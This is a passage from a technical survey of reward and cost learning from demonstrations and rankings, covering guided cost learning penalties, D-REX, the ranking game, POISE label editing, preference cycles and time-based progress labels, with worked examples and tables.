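The third step fits linear models of the robot's dynamics to the samples, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists the method as model-based.

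The loss can fall without limit unless the sample includes the demonstrations. The cost network outputs a sum of squares, so the cost can't go below zero, but training can keep raising the cost of the samples and drive the logarithm towards minus infinity. Including the demonstrations keeps their terms in the sum, and raising their cost lowers the logarithm by no more than it raises the first part of the loss. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) gives a further reason to include them: they have low cost by construction, so they cover the region that a poor sampler would miss.

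### Why small weights are not enough

A cost that is a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features has only a few weights to learn. Guided cost learning uses a neural network instead. In its simulated peg insertion task, a seven-joint arm pushes a peg into a hole. The network for this task had about 16,000 parameters and was trained on 20 demonstrations of 100 time steps each. Such a network can assign low cost to the recorded states and almost any cost to the states between them.

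Finn and colleagues considered the usual penalties on the squares or absolute values of the parameters too weak, because different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. For example, a single unit that computes $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ gives the same output with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ as with both weights at 1, but the squared penalty is 100.01 instead of 2. With the first pair of weights, adding 0.1 to $w_1$ changes the output by 1%, while adding 0.1 to $w_2$ doubles it. Because a penalty on the parameters gives little control over the shape of the cost, they penalised the cost's values along trajectories directly.

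They also initialised the network's inner layers to pass the state through unchanged, so the cost started simple and became more complicated only as the data required. They report that this improved generalisation.

### The second-difference penalty

The smoothness term compares each change in cost with the change before it:

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_{t} \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

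Here $c_t$ is the cost at moment $t$, and "lcr" stands for "local constant rate". The penalty is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate, and it applies to both demonstrations and samples.

The table shows four ways a learned cost might score the same five-moment demonstration. All four traces sum to 10, so the demonstration's own term in the loss is the same for each. The last two columns show two versions of the progress penalty, which the next subsection explains.

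| Cost trace | Second-difference penalty | Progress penalty as printed | Progress penalty with the margin's sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling: 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jagged: 4, 0, 3, 0, 3 | 121 | 8 | 32 |
| Flat: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rising: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

In the jagged trace, the cost changes by −4, +3, −3 and +3. The second differences are 7, −6 and 6, and their squares add up to 121.

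Suppose the cost depends only on where the robot is, and the robot can stop at any point. Under the jagged trace, it can stop at the second moment for a total cost of 4 instead of 10, so a policy trained on this cost would never finish the task. The second-difference penalty is high for traces with such false stopping points. But it is zero for the flat, falling and rising traces alike, although they reward waiting differently. Waiting at the start costs 10 under the flat trace, the same as completing the task, 20 under the falling trace, and nothing under the rising trace.

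The data may still correct a flat cost. If the sampler produces a trajectory in which the robot just waits, that trajectory enters the logarithm in the loss as a low-cost alternative, and training raises its cost. This works only for behaviour that the sampler produces.

The penalty also has a drawback where the true cost changes sharply. Finn and colleagues generated the peg-insertion demonstrations from a known cost that included a logarithm of the squared distance to the target, so it fell steeply near the target. If the peg moves in at a steady speed, the penalty works against recovering that cost. They acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes desirable, but found slowly changing costs good enough for every task they tried.

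The strength of the penalty depends on how often the robot records its state. Doubling the recording rate makes each second difference of a smooth cost about four times smaller, so its square is about 16 times smaller. The number of terms also doubles, so the total falls to about an eighth. An engineer who moves from 20 to 40 recordings per second with the same cost function therefore needs roughly eight times the penalty weight to keep the penalty equally strong.

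### The sign in the progress penalty

For tasks that consist of reaching a goal, Finn and colleagues wanted the cost to fall at every step of a demonstration. Their formula is

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_{t} \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2.$$

The text describes this term as encouraging the cost to decrease "strictly monotonically", but the formula is positive only when the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step. In the table, it penalises only the jagged trace. It does not penalise a flat trace or one that rises by exactly 1 at every step, so the cost could rise by 99 over 100 time steps without any penalty.

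With the opposite sign, the term becomes $[\max(0,\, c_t - c_{t-1} + 1)]^2$, which is zero only if the cost falls by at least 1 per step. This matches the description, and only the falling trace in the table has zero penalty.

The reversed version has a different problem, because its margin of 1 fixes the scale of the cost. To avoid any penalty, the cost would have to fall by at least 99 over a 100-step demonstration. If the robot pauses for one step at the start and then makes the same movement, the total includes the highest cost twice and leaves out the lowest. The total therefore rises by at least 99, and in the maximum-entropy model a trajectory whose cost is 99 higher is $e^{99}$ times less likely. The pause lasts only a twentieth of a second, and people who guide a robot arm by hand vary their timing by far more than that. A smaller margin would avoid most of this conflict. With no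 margin, the penalty applies to any rise in cost but again allows the cost to stay constant.

It's unclear which sign the experiments used. *Guided Policy Search*, the documentation for code that Finn, Levine and others released in 2016, covers policy training and doesn't list the cost-learning paper among its related work. A third-party reimplementation, MITRE's *Module ilpyt.agents.gcl_agent*, copies the formula with the minus sign. It's therefore worth testing the term on a flat trace before using it to encourage steady progress.

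### The ablation

Finn and colleagues tested the two penalties by removing one at a time in simulated reaching and peg insertion tasks. They compared the final distance to the target, averaged over four runs, in four settings.

- **Smoothness.** The second-difference penalty improved the results in all four settings, significantly so by their account. Without it, the arm failed to get the peg into the hole.
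- **Progress.** The progress penalty improved the results in three of the four settings.

The evidence for smoothness is fairly strong for such a small experiment, since the effect was consistent and made the difference between success and failure on peg insertion. The progress result is harder to interpret. If the experiments used the printed formula, the term that helped was a second restriction on sudden rises in cost, and the ablation doesn't show whether steady progress is a useful assumption. The comparison also had no version with a penalty on the parameters, so it didn't test the claim that such penalties are too weak.

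### A cost that holds only near the samples

Finn and colleagues then tried the method on one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had two tasks: placing a plate in a dish rack, and pouring almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to locate the target cup. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by guiding the arm.

The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't improve its sampler as it learns. Each result covers ten attempts and is either the share of attempts that put the plate in the right slot or the share of almonds that landed in the target cup. "Joint policy" means the policy trained together with the cost. "Reused cost" means a new policy trained afterwards on the finished cost.

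| Task and cost | Method | Joint policy | Reused cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, network | Guided cost learning | 100% | 100% |
| Dish rack, network | Relative entropy | not applicable | 0% |
| Pouring, linear cost | Guided cost learning | 0% | not tested |
| Pouring, linear cost | Relative entropy | not applicable | 0% |
| Pouring, network | Guided cost learning | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, network | Relative entropy | not applicable | 10% |

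The pouring figures are percentages of almonds, not of successful attempts. Each attempt started with 15 almonds in the cup, so 84.7% is about 127 of 150 almonds and 34% is 51 of 150.

Relative entropy failed completely on the dish rack, even with a smooth cost. It used the same kind of network and the same two penalties as guided cost learning, so the penalties can't explain the gap between the two methods. Guided cost learning's better sampling is the more likely explanation. The penalties also weren't enough when Finn and colleagues tried the harder problem of learning costs directly from image pixels, because the data didn't constrain the cost enough.

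The drop from 84.7% to 34% shows that the pouring cost could be trusted only in a narrow region. Training raises the cost of a bad trajectory only if that trajectory, or one much like it, is in the sample. The sampler started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations and moved in small steps, so most samples stayed close to the demonstrations. A new policy trained on the finished cost can reach states where the cost was never corrected, and if the cost there is low, the policy will learn to stay there. With joint training, the robot would visit those states, the trajectories would enter the sample, and the next update would raise their cost.

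Finn and colleagues offer a related explanation of why the policy can succeed where the cost fails. They argue that training on a new cup position provides information about how the task varies, which a fixed set of demonstrations lacks. They advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost. Another ICML reviewer was unconvinced by this explanation and asked for a scientific justification and evidence from other problems.

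That advice gives up much of the reason for learning a cost, which is the hope of using it in new situations. The dish-rack cost worked for new plate positions, but its test position lay among the demonstrated ones. A changed environment, such as a robot with a weaker motor, adds another difficulty. Cao and colleagues showed that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and those rewards can make different behaviour optimal in the changed environment. Smoothness over time doesn't remove either limit, because engineers can calculate it only along trajectories they already have.

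### What later work did with the two terms

One ICML reviewer singled out the two penalties as the part of the paper that other methods could use. Later code treats them as optional. MITRE's version leaves both off by default and warns that they slow training dramatically. It sums the penalties over the whole trajectory but adds them to a loss that averages over steps, so their influence grows with the length of the trajectory, and there is no adjustable weight to offset this. Its loops also stop one step early, so the penalties for the jagged trace come out as 85 and 4 instead of 121 and 8, and the final step, which shows whether a peg went in, is never checked.

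DI-engine's *Source code for ding.reward_model.guided_cost_reward_model*, another open-source version, includes neither penalty. Its loss averages over individual state-action pairs regardless of order, whereas both penalties are computed from consecutive steps.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, keep learning stable by limiting how much the reward may change from one training update to the next, but they don't require the reward to be smooth along a trajectory. For language models, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) proposes a smoothness term between successive tokens of a response.

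Penalising differences in reward between neighbouring inputs can also make the reward too flat. In a grid-world test in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), the reward learned without the penalty overfitted the observed trajectories. The reward learned with it was simpler, but lost the slope towards the goal that all the experts shared.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the smoothness idea but replaces the assumption of steady progress. Its task is capture the flag between teams of small boats, where a team can lose ground as well as gain it, and a reward that can only rise during an attempt can't represent this. The method instead compares endpoints. The final state of a won game should get a higher score than any initial state, and the final state of a lost game should get a lower score than any initial state.

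Their smoothness terms average the absolute first and second differences of the reward. The reason for smoothing is also different. They train on only one state in every 40 time steps, so the preference loss never adjusts the rewards of the states in between.

Absolute values penalise sudden jumps less than squares do. If the reward jumps by 10 in one step and is otherwise constant, the absolute second differences add up to 20, while the squared ones add up to 200. Absolute values therefore suit a game in which a capture changes the situation at once. But the first-difference term penalises progress, since before averaging it is 4 for the falling trace and 0 for the flat trace. The endpoint comparisons therefore have to provide the incentive to advance.

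Those comparisons also have a sign problem. If $d$ is the final reward minus the initial reward, a won game contributes $-\log\sigma(d)$, which levels off as $d$ grows. As printed, a lost game contributes $+\log\sigma(d)$, which falls without limit as the reward drops further over the game. The ordinary logistic loss with the two states swapped, $-\log\sigma(-d)$, would level off like the term for a won game.

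Crowley and colleagues tested the components by removing them one at a time and plotting the reward over a game. The full method gave a less noisy signal that followed captures and losses more closely, but they didn't train a policy on the learned reward. In the three games on the Charles River in Boston, the boats ran a policy copied from human demonstrations, so the results (a win, a loss and a draw) don't test the smoothness terms.

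## Ranking whole trajectories, and what to do when labels contradict

Demonstrations come from people trying to do a task well, so they contain little evidence about which failures are worse than others, and smoothness penalties add none. Ranking whole trajectories can provide this evidence. For example, a ranking can place spilling a few almonds above dropping the cup, which clean pours alone would not reveal. But rankings can be wrong, and they can contradict each other or the scores that come with them.

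### What a fit to expert behaviour misses

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) illustrates the problem with a single-decision task. To add numbers, suppose a robot can put a cup in the rack (true reward 1), leave it on the table (0) or drop it (−100). A learned reward of 1, 0 and 0 makes the expert's choice optimal, just as the true reward does, but it gives the same value to leaving the cup on the table and dropping it. If the rack is full one day, nothing in this reward will have trained the policy to leave the cup on the table rather than drop it.

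Their proposition shows only that such tasks exist, not that they are common. Ranking the three outcomes fixes the order of the learned rewards but not the gaps between them, so a reward of −1 for dropping the cup would satisfy the ranking just as well as −100 would.

For linear rewards, they also estimated how much each ranking contributes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the discounted feature totals of a trajectory. If B ranks above A, then

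$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)\big) > 0.$$

This condition limits the possible weights to a half-space, on one side of a plane through the origin. Knowing which policy is optimal gives such constraints only between that policy and each of the others. A full ranking adds constraints among the other policies, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. A strict ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell had to exclude by other means.

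If each random comparison removes half of the wrong weights that remain, the number of comparisons needed to remove a share $x$ of them is

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1-x}.$$

Removing 95% therefore takes about 4.3 comparisons, and removing 99% about 6.6.

These numbers are too optimistic as a guide to labelling. The derivation assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from all correct ones and that all wrong weights are equally easy to rule out. Weights close to the true ones are harder to rule out because they rank most pairs the same way. With only two features and comparisons spread evenly over all directions, the average share of weights left after $k$ comparisons is $1/(k+1)$, so removing 95% takes 19 comparisons.

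With many features, the halving is more accurate but narrows down the reward less. Five comparisons among rewards with 100 features leave at least 95 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any of the five. The argument also assumes that every ranking is correct, and a single wrong constraint would permanently exclude the true reward. The Bradley–Terry loss is less sensitive to errors because other comparisons can outweigh a wrong one.

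### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX (short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), produces rankings without asking anyone for them:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, which researchers call behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε.
3. Rank each trajectory above those with more noise, and fit a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss.
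4. Train a new policy on that reward.

The hope is that the learned reward extends the trend from noisy to clean behaviour beyond the demonstrator's own level. A theorem in the paper guarantees that the new policy beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return is far enough below the optimum. The required gap grows with the largest reward error in any state, so checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 requires a gap of more than 2 in return.

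D-REX depends on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse. If the copy picks the best action with probability β, the noisy version picks a wrong one with probability about $1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)$. For β = 0.7, this gives 30% without noise, 65% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The calculation assumes many possible actions, one right action per state and the same β everywhere. It also counts all mistakes equally, regardless of how much each one lowers the return. Brown and colleagues tested the assumption more directly on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased.

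In Breakout, a copy without noise can lose the ball and never release a new one, so a little noise improves its play. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 0.02. The learned reward also often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies remained at the start screen to collect it. To counter this, the researchers added trajectories of pure inaction and ranked them last. For the robots, they dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because such pairs were often ranked in the wrong order.

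These repairs don't address another problem with noise. Random actions make movement jerky, so the reward will learn to penalise jerkiness even in tasks where it doesn't matter. Rankings by people avoid this bias, but ranking is tedious, and people make errors when two attempts are of similar quality.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. With the simulated HalfCheetah robot, for example, its return was 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. The table shows the Atari scores and those of a policy that received a reward of 1 for every time step.

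| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The constant reward also beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games, so beating the demonstrator is weak evidence that a reward captures what the demonstrator wanted. Before training the Atari policies, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a logistic function, which makes the reward positive at every step and so rewards survival. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in either game without scoring. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game. Each D-REX score is also the best of three training runs by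 true score, and users without a true reward couldn't tell which run was best.

### The ranking game

The Bradley–Terry loss in D-REX sets no upper limit on the gap between two trajectories. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, use a regression loss with fixed targets instead. They describe learning as a game in which the reward model fits a set of rankings and the policy raises the resulting reward. The basic ranking places the expert above the current policy, and designers can add others. For each ranked pair, the loss is

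$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\big[r(s,a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\big[(r(s,a)-k)^2\big].$$

The first average runs over the steps of the worse behaviour and pulls their rewards towards 0. The second runs over the steps of the better behaviour and pulls their rewards towards $k$. If $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy take an action in a given state, the best reward is

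$$r^*(s,a) = k\,\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

With $k = 10$, a step that the expert takes three times as often as the policy gets a reward of 7.5. The reward lies between 0 and $k$ wherever there are data, so $k$ fixes its level and scale without a separate penalty.

The loss has a drawback because it gives every step of a trajectory the same target. If a robot carries a cup perfectly and then drops it, the loss also pulls the reward for carrying towards 0, and only better trajectories with the same movements pull it back up. Once the policy matches the expert, the formula gives $k/2$ for everything either of them does. By then the reward has guided the policy to its goal, but it no longer separates good steps from bad ones. This may be why Sikchi and colleagues found that they had not learned robust, reusable rewards. Finn and colleagues similarly advised keeping the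 policy and discarding the learned cost function.

They also proved a limit on how far the final policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the expert $\pi^E$. If $J$ is the expected return under the true reward, then

$$|J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)| \le \frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_\pi + 4R_{\max}\sqrt{2\varepsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

Here $R^E_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest possible true and learned rewards. The term $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the policy's shortfall under the learned reward, and $\varepsilon_r$ measures the reward model's error from limited data.

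Increasing $k$ doesn't necessarily tighten the bound, because $k$ can't exceed $R_{\max}$, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is in units of learned reward, so it will usually grow with $k$. If all three double, the bound stays the same. The bound is also very loose. Two returns can't differ by more than $R^E_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it is informative only if the square root is below 1/4. Even with a perfectly trained policy and $k = R_{\max}$, this requires $\varepsilon_r$ to be below about 0.00012. $k$ therefore has to be chosen empirically. Sikchi and colleagues tried several values and found that intermediate ones worked best, with $k = 10$ the best.

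### Interpolated rankings as a smoothing device

Sikchi and colleagues smooth the reward by generating extra rankings between the policy and the expert. They take one trajectory from each, pad them to equal length and average them step by step in varying proportions. In the simplest version the targets follow the same proportions, so with $k = 10$ an equal blend gets a target of 5 at every step. The reward then rises gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's, and the policy gets a useful signal even where neither trajectory went.

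These blends have the right order if the true reward is linear in the state, but may not otherwise. For example, if the policy's trajectory passes a table on the left and the expert's passes it on the right, the average goes through the table. Blending the trajectories of two walking robots that are out of step produces motion that matches no possible gait.

Extra rankings can also shrink the intended gap. Suppose the expert and an intermediate behaviour with target $k/2$ visit a state equally often, and the policy never does. The best reward for that state is then $0.75k$ instead of $k$. Sikchi and colleagues expected easier policy training to make up for this, and their experiments showed no loss of final performance.

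Those experiments used simulated robots and a single expert trajectory that included the expert's states but not its actions. The table shows the return after 2 million steps, scaled so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. f-IRL and OPOLO are earlier methods. The "older loss" makes the reward gap between the expert and the policy as large as possible, and the rest of its training set-up is the same as for the ranking game. "Latest data" means fitting the reward to the current policy's behaviour, and "all data" means fitting it to everything the policy has done so far.

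| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 97 | 96 | 101 | 71 | 78 |
| OPOLO | 90 | 89 | 79 | 93 | 25 |
| Older loss, latest data | 86 | 91 | 76 | 82 | 94 |
| Ranking game, latest data | 87 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Older loss, all data | 92 | 97 | 94 | 78 | 91 |
| Ranking game, all data | 99 | 101 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

On Humanoid, the older loss scores above 90 in this set-up, so the ranking loss can't explain most of the improvement over OPOLO. The ranking game adds an average of about 8 points across the five robots with the latest data and 6 with all data. Part of this gain may come from the interpolated rankings, although a separate ablation found that they contributed relatively little. They made training steadier and faster, and worked better than weight decay, spectral normalisation (which limits how strongly each network layer can amplify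 its input) or blending randomly chosen states.

No method that had only the expert's states could solve two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand, and interpolated rankings didn't help. The ranking game solved both when given ten additional trajectories ranked by their true reward. T-REX, the earlier method that D-REX uses to fit its reward, learns from rankings alone and failed with 10, 20 and even 50 ranked trajectories. Success therefore depended on combining expert data with real information about worse behaviour. But the rankings came from the true reward, so they were less noisy than human rankings would be.

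Sikchi and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random, and the policy for the door task still came close to the expert with 60% of them flipped. If flipping means reversing, most labels were wrong, so the policy can't have relied on the rankings being correct. The comparison with the expert, or simply seeing more trajectories, must have mattered more. This result covers only one task, and they list the lack of any way to handle noisy preferences as a limitation.

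### Scores that contradict comparisons

Contradictions are easiest to see when the same items have both scores and comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score robot videos and answers to questions about the videos from 1 to 5, and also compare the items in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. If a model trains on both kinds of label, the scores train it to rank one item in such a pair higher, while the comparison trains it to rank the other higher.

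Their remedy, called POISE, trusts the comparisons and edits the scores. It arranges the items from worst to best according to the comparisons, then looks for the closest scores that never decrease along that order:

$$\min_{\hat s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\hat s_i - s_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_1 \le \hat s_2 \le \dots \le \hat s_m.$$

Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and a simple procedure solves it exactly. Suppose the scores in order of preference are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The procedure works from left to right. Because the 2 is lower than the 3 before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, which gives 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. If that average had been lower than the score before it, the procedure would have merged that score too. Rounding halves upwards gives 1, 3, 3, 5.

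The share of reversals in the training labels falls from 20.15% to 0, which the method guarantees by construction. A pair counts as reversed only if the winner has the lower score, so ties don't count, and giving every item a 3 would also remove all reversals. In the example, the comparison ranks the third item above the second, but the edited scores rate them equally. A reward model trained on these scores no longer learns the wrong order for this pair, but it doesn't learn the right order from them either.

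One could instead require each score to exceed the previous one by at least 1. The closest solution in the example is 1, 2, 3, 5, which reproduces the whole order. The squared change is 2, compared with 0.5 for the unrounded tie and 1 for the rounded one. A five-point scale allows this for groups of up to five items, and Wang and colleagues' groups have at most three. However, even a narrow preference would force a full point of difference.

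Wang and colleagues proved that, before rounding, isotonic regression never moves the scores further from the true ones if the comparisons agree with the true order. If the true scores in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the squared error falls from 2 to 0.5. If the comparison was wrong and the original scores were right, editing raises the error from 0 to 0.5, or to 1 after rounding. They trusted comparisons because these agreed better with human judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for their own model, compared with 0.42 for scores. This supports the choice on average, but editing would carry any systematic bias in the comparisons into the scores.

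The test results are more useful than the zero. Consistency is the share of test pairs on which a model's scores agree with its own direct comparisons, and overall accuracy combines its accuracy on scores and on comparisons. All the models in the table build on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. RoboReward is an earlier reward model trained only on scores.

| Training | Consistency | Overall accuracy |
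|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 62.1 |
| RoboReward (baseline) | 57.3% | 67.8 |
| Scores and comparisons, unedited | 64.8% | 77.1 |
| The same, without the scores that POISE would change | 67.1% | 76.6 |
| The previous row, then reinforcement learning on the edited scores | 71.9% | 78.0 |

About half of the 14.6-point gain over RoboReward came from training on both kinds of label, before any editing. Removing the conflicting scores added 2.3 points, and reinforcement learning on their edited versions added 4.8. No run used reinforcement learning on the same items with their original scores, so extra training may account for part of the 4.8 points.

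The final model's scores and comparisons still contradict each other on 28% of test pairs. This is possible because the model writes them as separate answers. If a reward model instead outputs a single number and derives comparisons from it, its comparisons always match its scores, and the contradictions exist only in the labels.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

POISE needs comparisons that form an order. In Wang and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle, and experts relabelled those groups. There are more possible cycles in larger groups, and not all cycles are mistakes.

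Suppose three people rank three responses. The first prefers A, then B, then C; the second prefers B, then C, then A; and the third prefers C, then A, then B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show why no reward can fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two to one implies a score gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The three gaps around the circle would then add up to 2.08. But for any scores,

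$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model that could predict two thirds each time would reach 0.637. More labels can't close this gap, and neither can a penalty, since a penalty only affects which scalar reward is chosen. The equal scores also suggest indifference, although every comparison had a clear majority.

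When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the fitted ranking contradicts a majority. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, with equally many labels for each pair. On average, A wins 62.5% of its comparisons, B wins 45% and C wins 42.5%. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by these averages, so it places A above C even though 55% prefer C to A.

Dong and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the loss that cycles cause. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer one response to another. For three responses, let $C$ be the sum of the log-odds of $p$ around the circle, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the three pairs. For rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the preferences in the data, the extra loss is at least one eighteenth of the average of $\kappa C^2$ over random triples. In the even cycle, with responses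 drawn with replacement, the bound is 0.012 and the actual extra loss is 0.038.

A cycle in the preferences may go undetected if the reward model's internal features don't distinguish the responses. Dong and colleagues divide the extra loss into a part caused by merging different responses and a part caused by inconsistency among preferences between the responses the features do distinguish. In tests on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and types of sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as they made the features more detailed. They report that the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

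This doesn't mean coarse features are better in themselves. If detailed features preserve every distinction the coarse ones make, a model using them can copy the coarse model's scores, so its lowest possible loss on the same data can't be higher. A rise in the total must come from imperfect fitting or from detailed features that lose some of the coarse distinctions. For the same reason, a penalty that makes the model ignore distinctions may hide disagreement without resolving it.

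The alternative is to stop giving each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that a reward with several dimensions doesn't help if the system then adds them up. A model can instead score pairs directly, and swapping the two responses must flip the score's sign. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a model of this kind, which represents each response by a vector. In two dimensions, the score of A over B could be $a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced evenly around a circle, then give a score of 0.69 for each preference in the cycle, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about two thirds.

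This flexibility requires more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two approaches in a case where a true scalar reward exists. With 10 responses and 20 labels per pair, a scalar model can use 180 labels to estimate each response's score. An unrestricted model has only 20 for each pair, so its worst-case error bound is larger, and a policy has more room to exploit errors. Some pairwise models also take more compute to run because they have to process both responses together, so ranking 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. When cycles are rare or weak, a scalar reward is probably still the better choice.

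### Editing labels or penalising reversals

Engineers can also leave contradictory labels as they are and add a penalty for reversals during training. In the POISE example, let $a$ and $b$ be the learned scores of the two middle items, with labels 3 and 2 and a comparison that favours $b$. Adding $\lambda\max(0, a-b)^2$ to the squared error penalises only reversals. Adding the Bradley–Terry term $-\lambda\log\sigma(b-a)$ instead also rewards the correct order. If both scores can vary freely, training gives the following values for the gap $b-a$.

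| Penalty weight λ | Penalty on reversals only | Bradley–Terry term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 1.2 |

The reversal penalty never changes the order. As λ grows, its result approaches the tie that isotonic regression produces directly. With the Bradley–Terry term, the order matches the preference once λ exceeds 2 and follows the scores below that. So the penalty needs a margin or a Bradley–Terry term if the comparisons should decide the order rather than only remove conflicts.

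Editing needs no penalty weight, and people can inspect the changed labels before training. But isotonic regression in this form treats a preference of 51% and one of 99% alike, and it can't run until someone has broken every cycle. A penalty can weight each comparison by how many labellers agreed, whereas label smoothing with a fixed rate weakens all labels equally. A penalty also works when there are cycles, although it then produces a compromise without any warning. It makes sense to count the reversals and cycles before choosing a method. Editing is reasonable if a sample of human checks shows that the comparisons are usually right where the two kinds of label conflict. If both kinds are often wrong, a penalty is safer because it doesn't automatically favour either one.

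In either case, the test labels should stay as people gave them. Applying the same edits to the test set would itself remove contradictions there, so a better score would not be evidence of a better model. Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing on 7,030 human-annotated samples.

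## Ordering the moments within a trajectory by progress

A ranking of whole trajectories doesn't show which moments made one better than another. A failed attempt may have gone well until its last second, and a successful one may include a mistake that the robot later corrected. Scoring every moment by hand is slow, so many researchers label moments by when they occur, assuming that later moments of a successful demonstration are closer to completion and deserve higher scores. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way to label progress automatically.

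### Labels from the clock

One version of the idea is regression on normalised time. Each moment's label is the share of the demonstration that has passed,

$$y_t = \frac{t-t_0}{t_S-t_0},$$

where $t_0$ is the start and $t_S$ the moment of completion. The model learns to predict this number from camera images, so a moment 4 seconds into a 10-second demonstration should score 0.4.

The other version uses only the order of the moments. For two moments $i<j$ of the same demonstration, it applies the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r(s_j)-r(s_i))$, as Rank2Reward does with videos. Both versions aim for the steady progress that Finn and colleagues wanted from their 2016 penalty, but they take their training labels from time.

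Regression fixes the scale of the scores but ties them to the demonstrator's pace. Suppose one person grasps a cup after 4 of 10 seconds, and another waits for 10 seconds and then makes the same movements. The grasp is labelled 0.4 in the first demonstration and 0.7 in the second, so a model that sees only the scene will predict about 0.55. Ranking avoids this conflict but does not fix the scale. It also handles the wait badly, because the loss favours a higher score for each successive image even though the images are identical. Zhang and colleagues note that real progress is uneven, jumping when the robot reaches a subgoal and staying flat while it searches or lines up a part.

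### How a drop earns a reward

A more serious error occurs when progress goes backwards. Suppose a robot takes 10 seconds to move a cup from a table to a shelf and drops it on the way.

| Moment | Time label | Score that follows the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s: cup on the table | 0 | 0 |
| 3 s: cup in the gripper | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 s: cup just below the shelf | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 s: cup back on the table | 0.6 | 0.1 |
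| 8 s: cup in the air again | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 s: cup on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

If the robot's reward is the change in score, dropping the cup gives 0.1 under the time labels and -0.5 under the score that follows the cup.

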